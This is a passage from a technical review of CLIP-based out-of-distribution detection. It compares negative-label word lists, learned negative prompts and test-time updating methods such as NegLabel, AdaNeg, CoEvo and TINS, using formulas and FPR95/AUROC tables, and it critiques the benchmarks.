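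The ImageNet splits used to test NegPrompt are more relevant to that problem. On those splits, LoCoOp did worse than CoOp at distinguishing hunting dogs from other four-legged animals, but better when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution classes were both common ones. A detector that has learned to ignore grass must still distinguish a hunting dog from a wolf, and background patches contain no information about that difference.

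Li, Wu and colleagues compared three background methods on far-OOD sets and on near-OOD sets, whose images closely resemble ID classes. All three methods used 16 images per class.

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 33.47% | 57.50% | 81.00% |
| SCT | 31.41% | 56.93% | 81.07% |
| Mambo | 29.62% | 55.94% | 81.64% |
| Mambo with FoBoR | 29.08% | 54.78% | 81.97% |

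All four accept more than half of the near-OOD images. Replacing LoCoOp with Mambo lowers the error by 3.9 points on the far sets but only 1.6 on the near ones. The comparison includes neither CoOp nor MCM, so it can't show whether training on backgrounds helps with near-OOD images.

SubCoOp's results on similar subsets of ImageNet are also modest. Across four pairs of subsets, its FPR95 was between 0.9 and 2.1 points lower than SCT's, and its AUROC was only 0.1 points higher on average. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 20 similar classes as outliers, it still accepted 57.17% of the outliers as ID.

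## Negative labels from dictionaries and language models

If a tiger photo is an outlier, the simplest negative label for it is the word "tiger". CLIP already matches the word to pictures of tigers, so adding it to the texts in the softmax requires no training or photos. But nobody knows in advance what the outliers will be, so the detector needs a set of words that covers almost any outlier without matching the ID images.

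ZOC (Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2022) looks for such words separately for each image. A captioning model describes the image, and ZOC compares the image with words from that description as well as with the ID names. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe two ways this can fail. The captioner may describe a cat photo with a near-synonym such as "kitten", which fits so well that ZOC rejects the photo. And if the captioner never learned to name tigers, none of its words will fit a tiger. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt ZOC for ImageNet-1k with a newer captioner and used ChatGPT to remove words similar to the ID names. Its average FPR95 on the usual four outlier sets was still 85.19%, compared with 43.93% for MCM in the same table.

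### How NegLabel chooses and scores its words

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, uses one fixed list of words for all images. The candidates are tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English. CLIP's text encoder turns each candidate w and each ID name $y_k$ into a vector, and NegLabel measures how far the candidate is from the ID names:

$$d(w) = \text{5th percentile of } \{-\cos(w, y_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

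With 1,000 ID names, the 5th percentile distance is the distance to roughly the 50th closest name. NegLabel keeps the 10,000 candidates for which this distance is largest. Jiang and colleagues use a percentile so that a few unusual ID names can't distort the selection. The exact choice has little effect on average FPR95, which is 25.40% with the 5th percentile, 26.81% with the closest name and 25.63% with the median.

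The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the ID names. With $s_k$ as the image's similarity to ID name k and $n_j$ as its similarity to negative label j, it is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

ID-like prompts use the same formula with learned negatives. The temperature is 0.01. This is what a single negative label, "tiger", does to the three photos from earlier:

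| Photo | Similarity to "tiger" | MCM at τ = 0.01 | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Fluffy dog (ID) | 0.24 | 0.731 | 0.995 |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.31 | 0.976 | 0.018 |

As with ID-like prompts, resembling both a cat and a dog doesn't lower the fluffy dog's score. On ordinary ImageNet photos, adding up the ID names instead of taking only the best match makes little difference, improving AUROC by 0.3 percentage points and worsening FPR95 by 0.7. Jiang and colleagues expect it to help more when CLIP confuses the ID classes with each other.

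Some of the 10,000 words will fit an ID photo by accident. NegLabel limits their effect by splitting the list into 100 groups, computing a score for each group and averaging the scores. A word that fits a cat photo too well can then lower the average by at most 0.01. The same limit applies to correct matches, such as "tiger" with a tiger photo. To be detected as OOD, the photo also has to match words in other groups, perhaps "jungle", "stripe" and "fang". Grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%, and any number of groups from 50 to 1,000 gave similar results.

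Choosing the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card. Comparing an image with all 10,000 of them adds about a millisecond.

### How much depends on the dictionary

NegLabel's average FPR95 of 25.40% is well below CLIPN's 31.10%, although CLIPN was trained on millions of captions. NegLabel's result depends heavily on the source of its words. Jiang and colleagues tried several sources, and *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested NegLabel with a list of common English words. The figures are FPR95.

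| Source of negative labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |
| WordNet | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Sample from 370,000 English words | 3.25% | 25.93% | 43.09% | 50.11% | 30.59% |
| Common English words | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 48.06% |
| English Wikipedia titles | 20.89% | 36.05% | 47.48% | 86.68% | 47.78% |

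Two of these lists do worse on average than no negative labels, although Jiang and colleagues call the method robust across sources. Common words work about as well as WordNet on scenes but very badly on plants. WordNet contains thousands of plant names, which probably explains most of its success on iNaturalist. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute that success to plants being unlike the animals and foods that make up much of ImageNet. But that is true with any word list, so it can't explain why the common words fail.

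They also argue that it is fair for the dictionary to contain the names of the outliers if the dictionary is large enough, just as it is fair to test CLIP on subjects that its training data may have covered. This is reasonable for a general-purpose detector, but a user whose outliers have no good names in WordNet shouldn't expect an FPR95 of 2%.

The wording around each label matters almost as much. NegLabel puts every word into the template "The nice [label]." Replacing it with "A photo of a [label]." raises average FPR95 to 36.78%, and raises FPR95 on Textures from 43.56% to 72.11%. Jiang and colleagues compared eight templates on the same outlier sets that they used for the main results, so NegLabel's settings benefited from test data even though the method requires no training.

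### Why more words should help

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list with a simplified detector that only counts the words whose similarity to the image is above a cut-off. Suppose each word matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an outlier with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other words. The number of matches among $M$ words then follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is $p_1$ for an ID image and $p_2$ for an outlier.

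As M grows, the gap between the two means grows in proportion to M, but the spread around each mean grows only with its square root. The two distributions therefore overlap less and less. Using the normal approximation to the binomial, the share of outliers that the detector accepts along with 95% of ID images is

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

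where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%, FPR95 is about 14% with 1,000 words and about one in a billion with 10,000.

NegLabel's actual figure with 10,000 words is 25.40%, so the assumptions must be far from true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that words added later to the list are closer to the ID names, which brings $p_1$ closer to $p_2$, and that words overlap in meaning. A photo that matches "jungle", for example, will probably match "rainforest" too. The formula also gives every ID image the same $p_1$, but a cat photographed in a flower bed may match hundreds of plant names, and a longer list of plants won't make it look more like an ID image.

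On real images, a version of the counting detector accepted only 3.47% of the outliers from iNaturalist but 89.44% of those from Places. Evidently, counting negative matches is not enough to detect most outliers, and detection depends heavily on the comparison with the ID names.

The effect of the list's length fits the theory only up to a point. These are average FPR95 figures for the words furthest from the ID names and for random words from WordNet:

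| Number of words | Furthest words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 30.42% | 34.99% |
| 10,000 | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 26.56% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 31.67% | 34.03% |

Jiang and colleagues explain that the 100 furthest words are useless because they are also far from the outliers. AUROC was about 53% on all four sets, perhaps because nearly every score rounded to 1. Two hundred random words are enough to beat MCM. Selecting the words starts to help at around 2,000, and adding more beyond 10,000 does more harm than good.

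### Outliers that the list misses

The "tiger" example works only if "tiger" is on the list. NegLabel may well leave it out, because it favours words that are far from the ID names and "tiger" is close to "cat". It therefore tends to discard the words that would be the best negative labels for near-OOD images.

*Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Chen and Wu, 2025) reports that NegLabel excludes all animal and food words on ImageNet because so many ImageNet classes belong to those two categories. Restoring the words raised AUROC on near-OOD sets from 73.92% to 80.79% but lowered it on the usual four sets from 94.28% to 93.39%. Tuning the list on the usual sets alone would therefore favor keeping the exclusion, even though it makes the detector much worse at rejecting near-OOD images.

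Lee and colleagues also change how they choose words for the list. They use a language model to generate broader categories for the ID names and a short description of each category's typical background. They subtract the background's text vector from the category's, then choose the words furthest from the resulting vectors. This lowered average FPR95 on the usual datasets to 21.34%. Without the subtraction it was 26.44%, so the broader categories alone did not help.

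They then ran a harder test that mixed restyled ID images with ordinary ones. Their word list wrongly accepted 66.52% of near-OOD images, compared with 76.97% for NegLabel and 90.91% for LoCoOp. On far-OOD images, its error rate was slightly higher than NegLabel's (32.53% against 28.80%).

Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE), a 2024 method, gets its negative labels from a language model instead of a dictionary. The model takes the ID class names and generates other classes that look similar. For "cat", it might generate "lynx" or "tiger". This suits near-OOD images better than choosing distant words, provided that the model generates the right classes.

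Other outliers have no good single-word name. CSP (conjugated semantic pool), also from 2024, extends NegLabel's list with phrases that combine a WordNet adjective with a general noun such as "creature", "item" or "area". The phrase "pinnate-leaved item", for example, could match many objects that the dictionary doesn't name. The gain over NegLabel seems small. In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) compared the two methods on four outlier sets that contain few mislabelled ID images, and average FPR95 was 34.47% for CSP and 35.11% for NegLabel.

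### Words that fit ID images

A longer list also brings in more words that fit ID images. Ding and Pang (2024) ran into this in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* when they added 11,508 nouns to CLIPN and its average FPR95 rose from 31.10% to 35.60%. They had first removed the names of all the ID and test outlier classes, which makes their test stricter than NegLabel's. NegLabel gets about the same result with random words, 34.69%. Unselected words thus seem to lead to an FPR95 of around 35%, which is an improvement for MCM but not for CLIPN.

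Their method, outlier label exposure (OLE), compresses the list. It sorts the nouns' text vectors into 500 clusters, replaces each cluster with its centre, and filters the centres to keep the 50 furthest from the ID names. This lowered FPR95 to 26.51%, compared with 31.45% for clustering alone and 32.73% for filtering alone.

OLE then adds 150 harder negatives between the known classes and the remaining centres. If e is the vector of an ID name at the edge of its own cluster and o is the closest centre, the new negative is

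$$\tilde{o} = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha e$$

with α drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. These brought FPR95 down to 24.12%. OLE does slightly better than NegLabel with only 200 negatives, but it also needs CLIPN's trained encoder, and most of its negatives no longer correspond to any word. On ImageNet-O, a set of images that fooled an earlier classifier, it only reduced CLIPN's FPR95 from 54.30% to 52.55%.

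#### Removing bad words one by one

NegRefine uses real words as negative labels and removes the ones that cause mistakes. In one of Ansari and colleagues' examples, a photo of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy", an ID name, and 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". CLIP often gives the more specific text a higher similarity. With only these two texts, NegLabel's score for the photo would be 0.05.

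NegLabel's percentile rule may explain how such a label gets onto the list. ImageNet has very few flower classes, so the 50th closest ID name to a kind of daisy is something unrelated, and the label looks distant even though it nearly duplicates one class.

Place names cause similar errors. One beach photo matches "costa rica" (0.315) better than "beach" (0.275), although it doesn't show Costa Rica.

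Ansari and colleagues start from CSP's list and ask a language model whether each label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten closest ID names. They removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories this way. The subcategories did slightly more harm, although there were far fewer of them. With the rest of the method in place, removing only the subcategories lowered FPR95 from 31.70% to 30.82%, while removing only the proper nouns lowered it to 31.09%.

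Some negative labels are correct descriptions of an ID photo. A picture of a bee on a flower matches "tickseed sunflower" at 0.319 and "bee" at 0.302, and both things are there. Deleting the flower's name would not solve the general problem, so NegRefine also tests the joint text "bee and tickseed sunflower". Its similarity is 0.344, and the increase suggests that the bee is in the picture too. With t as the similarity to the joint text and n as the similarity to the negative label alone, the method computes

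$$S_{\text{MM}} = \frac{e^{t/\tau}}{e^{t/\tau} + e^{n/\tau}}$$

which is 0.92 here. It takes the highest value among all pairs of the five best ID names and the five best negative labels, doubles it and adds it to NegLabel's score.

Joint texts can also raise the similarity for outliers. In one of the paper's examples, the increase was 0.016 for an outlier and 0.048 and 0.062 for two ID photos, so the score has to separate larger increases from smaller ones. The step is also slower than NegLabel because NegRefine needs up to 25 new joint texts for each image, whereas the detector can store NegLabel's text vectors in advance.

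The filters and the joint texts together lowered CSP's FPR95 from 34.47% to 30.12% on the four cleaner outlier sets. Either one alone lowered it to just under 32%.

#### Subtracting the effect of bad words

Peng and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, try to correct for bad words without identifying them. They treat the dictionary as a mixture in which a share π of the words fits some ID class and the rest are true negatives. If E stands for the average of $e^{n/\tau}$ over a set of words, then

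$$E_{\text{negative}} = \frac{E_{\text{all}} - \pi E_{\text{positive}}}{1-\pi}$$

They estimate $E_{\text{all}}$ from 12,000 dictionary words. For $E_{\text{positive}}$, they add a little random noise to the vectors of the ID names and use the noisy vectors as stand-ins for words with similar meanings. They set π to 0.5. The resulting estimate replaces the negative labels' contribution to NegLabel's score.

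Average FPR95 on the usual four sets fell to 22.37%, three percentage points below NegLabel, but the subtraction may not be the reason. The noise is so small that the stand-ins are almost identical to the ID names, which makes the subtracted term nearly a fixed fraction of the ID total already in the score. Within one group of words, the score then still depends only on the ratio of the negative total to the ID total, so it ranks images in almost the same order as NegLabel would with those words.

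The choice of words is a more likely cause. Peng and colleagues take words from dense regions of the dictionary, meaning words with many close neighbours, instead of looking for words far from the ID names. Their main experiments don't test this change separately from the subtraction.

They also prove a bound on the error of their estimate, which shrinks as the number of words grows. But when the similarities are multiplied by 100, as a temperature of 0.01 requires, the bound contains a factor of $e^{150}$, so it is too loose to be useful for 12,000 words.

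The method's advantage holds when the style of the ID images changes. These are average FPR95 figures over the usual outlier sets:

| ID images | MCM | NegLabel | Debiased mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 70.13% | 27.42% | 26.09% |
| Unusually difficult photos | 80.88% | 43.23% | 38.74% |
| Artistic renditions | 76.72% | 20.63% | 18.44% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.61% | 29.77% | 26.67% |
| Average | 70.84% | 30.26% | 27.49% |

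For sketches against Places, the paper prints an FPR95 of 68.46%, but the average implies about 38.46%. Most of the improvement over MCM comes from having negative labels at all. NegLabel also adds the scores of the ID classes together, so confusion between these classes, which is common with sketches, matters less than it does for MCM.

### Words compared with learned vectors

The table below compares the average FPR95 of word lists and trained methods, all with CLIP-B/16. The cleaner sets are the four that Ansari and colleagues used, including iNaturalist.

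| Method | ID photos per class | Usual four sets | Cleaner four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 43.93% | 52.59% |
| CLIPN | 0 | 31.10% | 39.39% |
| NegLabel | 0 | 25.40% | 35.11% |
| CLIPN with OLE | 0 | 24.12% | – |
| Debiased mining | 0 | 22.37% | – |
| Lee and colleagues, untrained | 0 | 21.34% | – |
| CSP | 0 | – | 34.47% |
| NegRefine | 0 | – | 30.12% |
| LSN | 64 | 30.22% | – |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 23.01% (37.34% in a later test) | – |

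On the full ImageNet list, it isn't clear that learned negative prompts are worth the photos and training time they need. Two of the untrained word lists beat even NegPrompt's original result, and NegLabel beats NegPrompt's later result by a wide margin.

Learning negative prompts seems to work better than taking negative labels from a dictionary when there are fewer classes. On the same 100 ImageNet classes, LSN's best version had an FPR95 of 8.56%, while NegLabel had 12.84%. LSN used 128 photos of each class, which many users won't have.

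A word list is also less sensitive to the image encoder. With ResNet-50, NegLabel's FPR95 was 30.70% and NegPrompt's was 57.19%.

Like NegPrompt, NegLabel can add a new class from its name, without photos. But when a user adds "rabbit", NegLabel has to choose its negative labels again, because "hare" may be on the old list. If a rabbit photo has a similarity of 0.30 to "rabbit" and 0.31 to "hare", the ID share is only 0.27 when counting just those two words. Choosing again takes minutes and tends to remove words close to the new name, although the percentile rule can miss some of them.

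In existing tests, negative labels made of words work better than learned negative prompts when the class list changes. In Zhu and colleagues' transfer tests, NegLabel accepted about a third fewer outliers than NegPrompt. NegLabel, which has no training photos to overfit, also had less than half NegPrompt's average FPR95 on the four restyled or newly collected versions of ImageNet above.

People can also read a word list and correct it. Ansari and colleagues found "costa rica" by checking which labels scored higher than the correct class name, and a developer who expects tigers can add "tiger". Nobody can inspect a learned context vector this way. Still, reading a label doesn't reveal which images CLIP will match with it. "Costa rica" looks harmless, but CLIP can match it with a beach photo.

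Learned vectors have an advantage where words describe the outliers poorly, as with textures, which may be easy to recognise but hard to name. In its original tests, NegPrompt beat NegLabel by about eight percentage points on both Places and Textures, while NegLabel did better on plants and on SUN. Neither approach is reliable on near-OOD images. On NINCO, one of the cleaner sets and the hardest of the four, NegLabel accepted 68.70% of outliers, CLIPN 66.51% and NegRefine 61.96%. A fixed word list also can't adapt to the outliers in the test data, so methods such as AdaNeg use test images to revise the negatives.

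Negative word lists can also be combined with training. Lee and colleagues keep their word list as the negatives and train the positive prompts on ID photos, with random crops as pseudo-outliers. They then train a few extra vectors for the image encoder. To preserve CLIP's pretrained knowledge, they average each learned class vector with the original one. With 16 photos per class, FPR95 on the usual four sets fell from 21.34% to 10.40%. In their harder test with restyled ID images, it fell from 66.52% to 51.35% on near-OOD images, which means the method still accepted about half of those images as ID.

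## Updating the negatives while the detector runs

The methods described so far fix their negatives before the first test image arrives, so a detector that rejects a photo of a tiger can't use it to recognise the next tiger. Several newer methods revise the negatives during use, based on the images they receive.

MCM, NegLabel and NegPrompt give an image the same score whenever it arrives. With test-time updating, the score also depends on earlier images, which may include the kind of outliers the detector has to reject. These images are unlabeled, but they carry information that class names and ID photos can't provide. In their survey, Li and colleagues therefore class AdaNeg, the first method below, among the methods that see outlier images, although its own results table lists it as zero-shot.

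### AdaNeg: a memory of past images

*AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) starts from Jiang and colleagues' NegLabel score, which is the share of an image's total similarity that goes to the ID names. It adds a memory with ten slots for each ID name and each of the 10,000 negative labels.

AdaNeg stores an image in memory as an outlier if its NegLabel score is below 0.25, and as an ID image if the score is at least 0.75. It doesn't store images that score in between. It files each outlier under the closest negative label and each ID image under the closest ID label, so a tiger photo might go under "jungle". When a label's slots are full, a new image replaces the least clear-cut stored image, the one whose score is closest to 0.5, but only if the new image's score is further from 0.5.

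AdaNeg then builds a new vector for every label from its text vector and stored images. If v is the vector of the test image and $M_i$ is the set of vectors for label i, the new vector is

$$c'_i = \text{normalise}\left(\sum_{m \in M_i} e^{-5.5\,(1 - v \cdot m)}\, m\right)$$

Vectors that resemble the test image get more weight. Suppose a second tiger image has a similarity of 0.25 to the word "jungle" and 0.80 to the tiger photo stored under that word. The photo gets about 20 times the weight of the word, so the image's similarity to the new vector for "jungle" is 0.80, up from 0.25. AdaNeg puts the new vectors into NegLabel's formula to get an image-based score, multiplies that score by 0.1 and adds it to the original score.

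Average FPR95 on the usual four outlier sets fell from 25.40% to 18.92%. It more than halved on SUN, from 20.53% to 9.50%, but fell only slightly on Places, from 35.59% to 34.34%. CSP, which extends NegLabel's word list and updates nothing while running, averages 17.51%, so improving the fixed list lowered FPR95 slightly more than adding the memory did. The memory takes up 215 MB and slows the detector from 592 to 476 images per second.

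AdaNeg also works with learned negative prompts, lowering NegPrompt's average FPR95 from 23.27% to 17.62%. Its baseline results for NegPrompt differ slightly from the published ones on every outlier set, so Zhang and Zhang probably ran the method themselves. Their 23.27% average is much closer to the original 23.01% than to the 37.34% found in later tests.

### CoEvo: new words as well as stored images

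AdaNeg never changes its list of negative words. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, update both words and images. Their method, CoEvo, has a text cache that starts with the words from NegLabel or CSP, and a visual cache much like AdaNeg's memory. It processes each image in five steps:

1. Compute a preliminary score, with a weight of 0.8 on the text cache and 0.2 on the visual cache.
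2. Compare the score with a threshold, chosen to split recent scores into two groups with as little spread as possible within each. If the score is close to the threshold, skip to step 5.
3. If the image looks OOD, add the five dictionary words that match it best to the negatives. If it looks ID, add the five that match it worst.
4. Store the image in the visual cache, under the closest ID name or negative word.
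5. Compute the final score from the updated caches with the weights reversed, 0.2 for text and 0.8 for images.

This can repair a gap in NegLabel's list. If "tiger" is missing but "jungle" and "stripe" are enough to reject the first tiger, step 3 will probably add "tiger". But the published rule doesn't compare new words with the ID names, so if CoEvo wrongly rejects the fluffy dog from earlier, "puppy" could become a negative word. A similarity of 0.31 to "puppy" would limit the dog's text score to 0.16. Correct decisions carry a risk too, because a word that matches a cat photo very badly, such as "stallion", may match horses well.

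The abstract reports that CoEvo cuts FPR95 on ImageNet-1k by 45.98%. This is a relative cut, from AdaNeg's 18.92% to CoEvo's 10.22%, or 8.7 percentage points. CSP was the better earlier method on this measure, at 17.51%, and the relative cut from that figure is 41.6%. Tang and colleagues' speed comparison lists different baseline figures, 17.10% for AdaNeg and 21.33% for CSP, and the cut from AdaNeg's figure there would be 40.2%. The improvement is large in each case.

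In the ablation, FPR95 was 24.97% with no updating, 21.77% when only the words were updated, 17.41% when only the visual cache was updated, and 10.22% when both were. Updating both reduced FPR95 by more than the sum of the two separate reductions, which supports the claim that each cache helps the other.

The explanation for reversing the weights is less convincing. Tang and colleagues say the visual cache should get less weight while it is nearly empty and more once it fills. But the weights reverse for every image, so even the first image's final score is 80% visual. Reversing them did help at the chosen setting, perhaps because text is more reliable for deciding what to store.

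### Asking a multimodal model about suspected outliers

A detector can get negative texts from a model that describes images instead of from a dictionary. *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a chatbot that accepts images. It discards past images with a NegLabel score of 0.9 or more and treats the lowest-scoring half of the rest as suspected outliers. LLaVA describes each suspected outlier in under eight words, without using the ID name that CLIP predicted. These descriptions, such as "A boat on water under a cloudy sky", become negative texts.

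A description like "a striped cat in long grass" wouldn't separate a tiger from a cat, so ANTS also prompts LLaVA for the names of things that look like certain ID classes. It does this only for the 8% of classes that CLIP has predicted most often so far, on the assumption that outliers cause the extra predictions. That assumption suits ImageNet's test set, which has 50 images of every class. But if a user's images contain many horses, "horse" will be among the most common predictions even without outliers.

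ANTS has an average FPR95 of 11.20% on the usual sets. Its abstract reports a 3.1% reduction, which is in percentage points, unlike CoEvo's figure.

Each description takes 72.55 milliseconds and each request for similar names takes 28.75, compared with 2.59 for CLIP to process an image. Averaged over all images, the descriptions add 0.18 milliseconds and the requests add 0.06, for a total of 2.84 per image. On the same graphics card, NegLabel takes 2.61 and AdaNeg takes 2.70.

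Those averages imply about one description for every 400 images, which is hard to reconcile with ANTS's setting of 10,000 negative sentences. Writing 10,000 descriptions one at a time during a test with 60,000 images would add about 12 milliseconds per image. The average may be low because each call produces many sentences. The added time would also rise with the number of outliers, and LLaVA requires additional graphics memory.

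### Learning new vectors during use

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that text vectors are the wrong way to represent any class, ID or OOD. CLIP's text and image vectors occupy somewhat different regions, so the best vector for recognising cat photos generally isn't the vector of any text. Their method starts with NegLabel's text vectors and adjusts them slightly after each clear-cut image, using CLIP's own predictions as labels. Images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 adjust the ID vectors, and those with a score of at most 0.05 adjust the negatives.

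Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, come closest to learning a negative prompt at test time. For each suspected outlier, TINS keeps the words "a photo of" and trains one vector after them for 30 steps. With t as the resulting text vector, v as the image vector and $\mu_c$ as the average vector of 16 ID photos of class c, it minimises

$$L = 1 - \cos(t, v) + \frac{0.3}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(1 + \cos(t, \mu_c)\right)$$

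The first part matches the prompt to the outlier, and the second moves it away from the ID photos. With 1,000 classes, the second part barely penalizes a prompt that closely resembles just one of them. TINS therefore also discards any prompt that matches a class's photos at least as well as the class's own name does.

This table compares the methods on the usual four sets and on the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD, a benchmark that groups outliers by difficulty:

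| Method | What changes during use | Usual sets, FPR95 | Near-OOD, FPR95 | Near-OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | Nothing | 25.40% | 69.45% | 75.18% |
| CSP | Nothing | 17.51% | 73.14% | 74.88% |
| AdaNeg | Stored images | 18.92% | 67.51% | 76.70% |
| ANTS | Descriptions and similar names | 11.20% | 60.98% | 82.15% |
| CoEvo | Words and stored images | 10.22% | 64.64% | 75.37% |
| Hu and colleagues | ID and negative vectors | 12.79% | 52.86% | 85.80% |
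| TINS | Learned negative prompts | 6.72% | 57.88% | 82.65% |

CoEvo performs much better than NegLabel on the usual test sets, but the two have almost the same AUROC on near-OOD images. All five updating methods still accept more than half of the near-OOD images as in-distribution.

### Mistakes that feed back

Near-OOD images are hard for these methods partly because a detector can mistake them for ID images and then use them to score later images. If NegLabel gives a tiger a score of 0.90, AdaNeg stores the photo under "cat", and the next tiger looks even more like an ID image. AdaNeg can also store an unusual cat photo as an outlier, which lowers the scores of later cats.

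A bad entry in AdaNeg's memory can't lead to more, because AdaNeg selects entries using the original NegLabel score, which is fixed. ANTS and Hu and colleagues' method also select images with this score. CoEvo does have a feedback loop, because its preliminary score comes from caches that earlier decisions have altered.

CoEvo also tends to reinforce its own decisions. According to the published algorithm, it stores an image before computing the final score, so it compares the image partly with itself. That comparison makes up most of the visual score, which has a weight of 0.8. AdaNeg also stores the image first, but its image-based score has a weight of only 0.1.

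As safeguards, Tang and colleagues leave the ID text vectors fixed, skip images near the threshold, and prefer clear-cut images when the visual cache is full. Their results improved steadily as they skipped more of the doubtful images, which suggests that wrong entries make detection worse. They acknowledge that these rules may work poorly with very noisy images or deliberate attacks.

Two ablations show more directly that careless updating can be worse than not updating at all. When ANTS described past images without first selecting suspected outliers, its FPR95 on far-OOD sets was 43.87%, compared with 19.22% with the selection and 27.34% for NegLabel, which keeps its negatives fixed. When Yang and colleagues removed all of TINS's safeguards, its FPR95 on the usual sets was 44.32%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel.

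Most of TINS's recovery came from changes to the score, although Yang and colleagues emphasise contamination by ID images. As new negatives accumulate, the denominator of the score grows and even ID images score lower. Averaging the negatives within groups cut FPR95 from 44.32% to 24.00%, and shuffling them between groups cut it to 9.87%. Moving the prompts away from ID photos then cut it to 6.68%.

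Shuffling helps because, as in NegLabel, each group has only a limited effect on the final score. Suppose the ID names contribute 1 in each of two groups, and the matching negatives contribute 2 in total. If one group holds all the matching negatives, the score is the average of 1/3 and 1, or 0.67. If each group holds half of them, the score is 0.50. Without shuffling, the newly learned negatives end up together in a few groups, and an outlier that matches them keeps a high score.

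### The share of outliers and the order of images

Once a detector updates itself, its FPR95 does depend on how common outliers are. Zhang and Zhang varied the mixture of ImageNet and SUN images and measured FPR95:

| ID images per outlier | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 22.42% | 21.00% | 20.50% |
| 1/10 | 21.11% | 12.49% | 12.22% |
| 1 | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
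| 10 | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 100 | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 1,000 | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

AdaNeg works best when half the images are outliers. At 100 ID images per outlier, its advantage over NegLabel almost disappears, and at 1,000 it does worse. Zhang and Zhang found that the memory then contains too many misclassified images. Suppose 60% of outliers and 1% of ID images score below 0.25 and are stored as outliers. The share of stored "outliers" that are really ID images would then rise from under 2% in an even mixture to 94% at 1,000 ID images per outlier.

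The remedy, the adaptive gap, estimates the share of ID images among the last 10,000 and tightens the rule accordingly. If 99% seem to be ID, an image has to score below 0.005 instead of 0.25 to count as an outlier. This restored a clear advantage even at 1,000 to 1.

CoEvo also gains less when outliers are rare. Starting from CSP's words, it beats CSP by 11 points in an even mixture but by fewer than 3 with 100 ID images per outlier. Tang and colleagues didn't test the 1,000-to-1 mixture in which AdaNeg fell behind.

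The order of the images seems to matter less. Zhang and Zhang shuffled the images three times and AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points, but each shuffle mixed ID images and outliers throughout. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 12.79% with shuffled images, 13.28% with all the ID images first and 13.75% with all the outliers first.

A sudden change in the kind of outlier can do more damage. AdaNeg's tests avoid this problem by emptying the memory before each outlier set, but in real use there is no signal that the outliers have changed, for example from plants to textures. Yang and colleagues ran the four sets one after another without a reset, in four different orders. TINS's average FPR95 rose from 6.72% to 9.60%, and to 14.11% without the buffer that lets it restore prompts it had set aside. Hu and colleagues' method stayed between 12.60% and 13.50% in a similar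 test. Their comparison doesn't show how AdaNeg performs under these changes, because it reuses AdaNeg's result from the ordinary test.

### Comparisons with fixed detectors

Results tables often list these methods beside NegLabel and MCM, even though the updating methods use more information. In a test on SUN, an updating detector can draw on thousands of SUN images, while NegLabel scores each image independently. TINS also uses 16,000 ID photos, and Yang and colleagues chose its main settings on the same four outlier sets they used for the headline result.

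Such updating still helps users who can accept it, even over a short run. With only 900 images from ImageNet and SUN, AdaNeg's FPR95 was 10.12%, compared with 20.44% for NegLabel. However, 400 of the 900 images were outliers, which is close to AdaNeg's best case.

FPR95 also doesn't account for a practical difficulty. The tests set the threshold after all the images have been scored, but a user has to choose it before the outliers arrive. Later updates can also change the scores of ID images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them at first may accept fewer later.

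## How hard the tests are

FPR95 is only meaningful if the images in the OOD set are outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of several OOD sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet. Excluding the few images they couldn't judge, 59.5% of those from Places contained an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as did 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. They didn't check SUN, but the count by Bai and colleagues described earlier gives a share of about 36%.

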